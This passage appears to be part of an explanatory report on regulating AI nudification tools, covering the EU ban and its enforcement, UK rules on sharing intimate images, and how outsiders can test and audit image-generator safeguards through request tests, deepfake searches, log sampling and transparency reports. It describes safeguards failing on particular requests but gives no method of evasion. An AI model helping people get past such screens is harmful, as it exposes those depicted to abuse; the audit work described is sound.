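Before the text was final, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but asked for careful drafting so that it would not prohibit legitimate uses. The final version allows virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations, provided that they expose no intimate parts or have the person's explicit consent. It also allows legitimate testing of child-abuse safeguards where national law provides a defence, so some providers can lawfully run tests that would otherwise be a crime.

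National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the EU ban on AI nudification apps, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation may still change. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect.

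The UK measures that took shape in autumn 2026 concern the sharing of images rather than their generation. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. A company such as X, which runs both an image generator and a social network, has to consider what its users share as well as what Grok generates.

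### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can send a set of requests, record the refusals and judge the pictures, as Reuters did with Grok. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails on particular requests or that a competitor handles them better, but not how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use. The provider may also change the system during the test, or suspend the tester's account for sending the requests the test requires.

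Outsiders can also look for the pictures online. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women, were live on these sites. Many of the other findings were pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography, or search results for content that was no longer there. The audit measures exposure to harm, but it can't show which generator made a picture or how many attempts other generators refused.

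Providers could close much of this gap by giving independent researchers a fixed version of the system, accounts that won't be suspended for testing, and information about which stage blocked each request. Researchers could then find out whether the prompt screen or the image check had failed, which nobody outside Microsoft could do in 2024. Providers can restrict this access to vetted people so that it doesn't help those trying to evade the screen.

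To check how well the screen performs on real traffic, an auditor needs to draw random cases from the provider's logs. If the auditor labelled 100,000 delivered pictures and found ten violations, the estimated rate would be 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. A separate sample of refusals would show how many were wrong. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information from the companies it supervises and inspect them, so it could run such an audit even if the provider objected.

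Regular public reports would help everyone else. X's quarterly reports to the UK regulator Ofcom, on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, are a partial precedent. A report on an image generator should give the number of requests, the refusals by rule, estimates of how often the screen allowed harmful requests and refused harmless ones, the results of appeals, the number of suspended accounts, and how long known weaknesses went unfixed. A count of blocked requests alone would be nearly useless, since it could double if the screen improved, if it began refusing harmless requests, or if twice as many people tried to misuse the generator.
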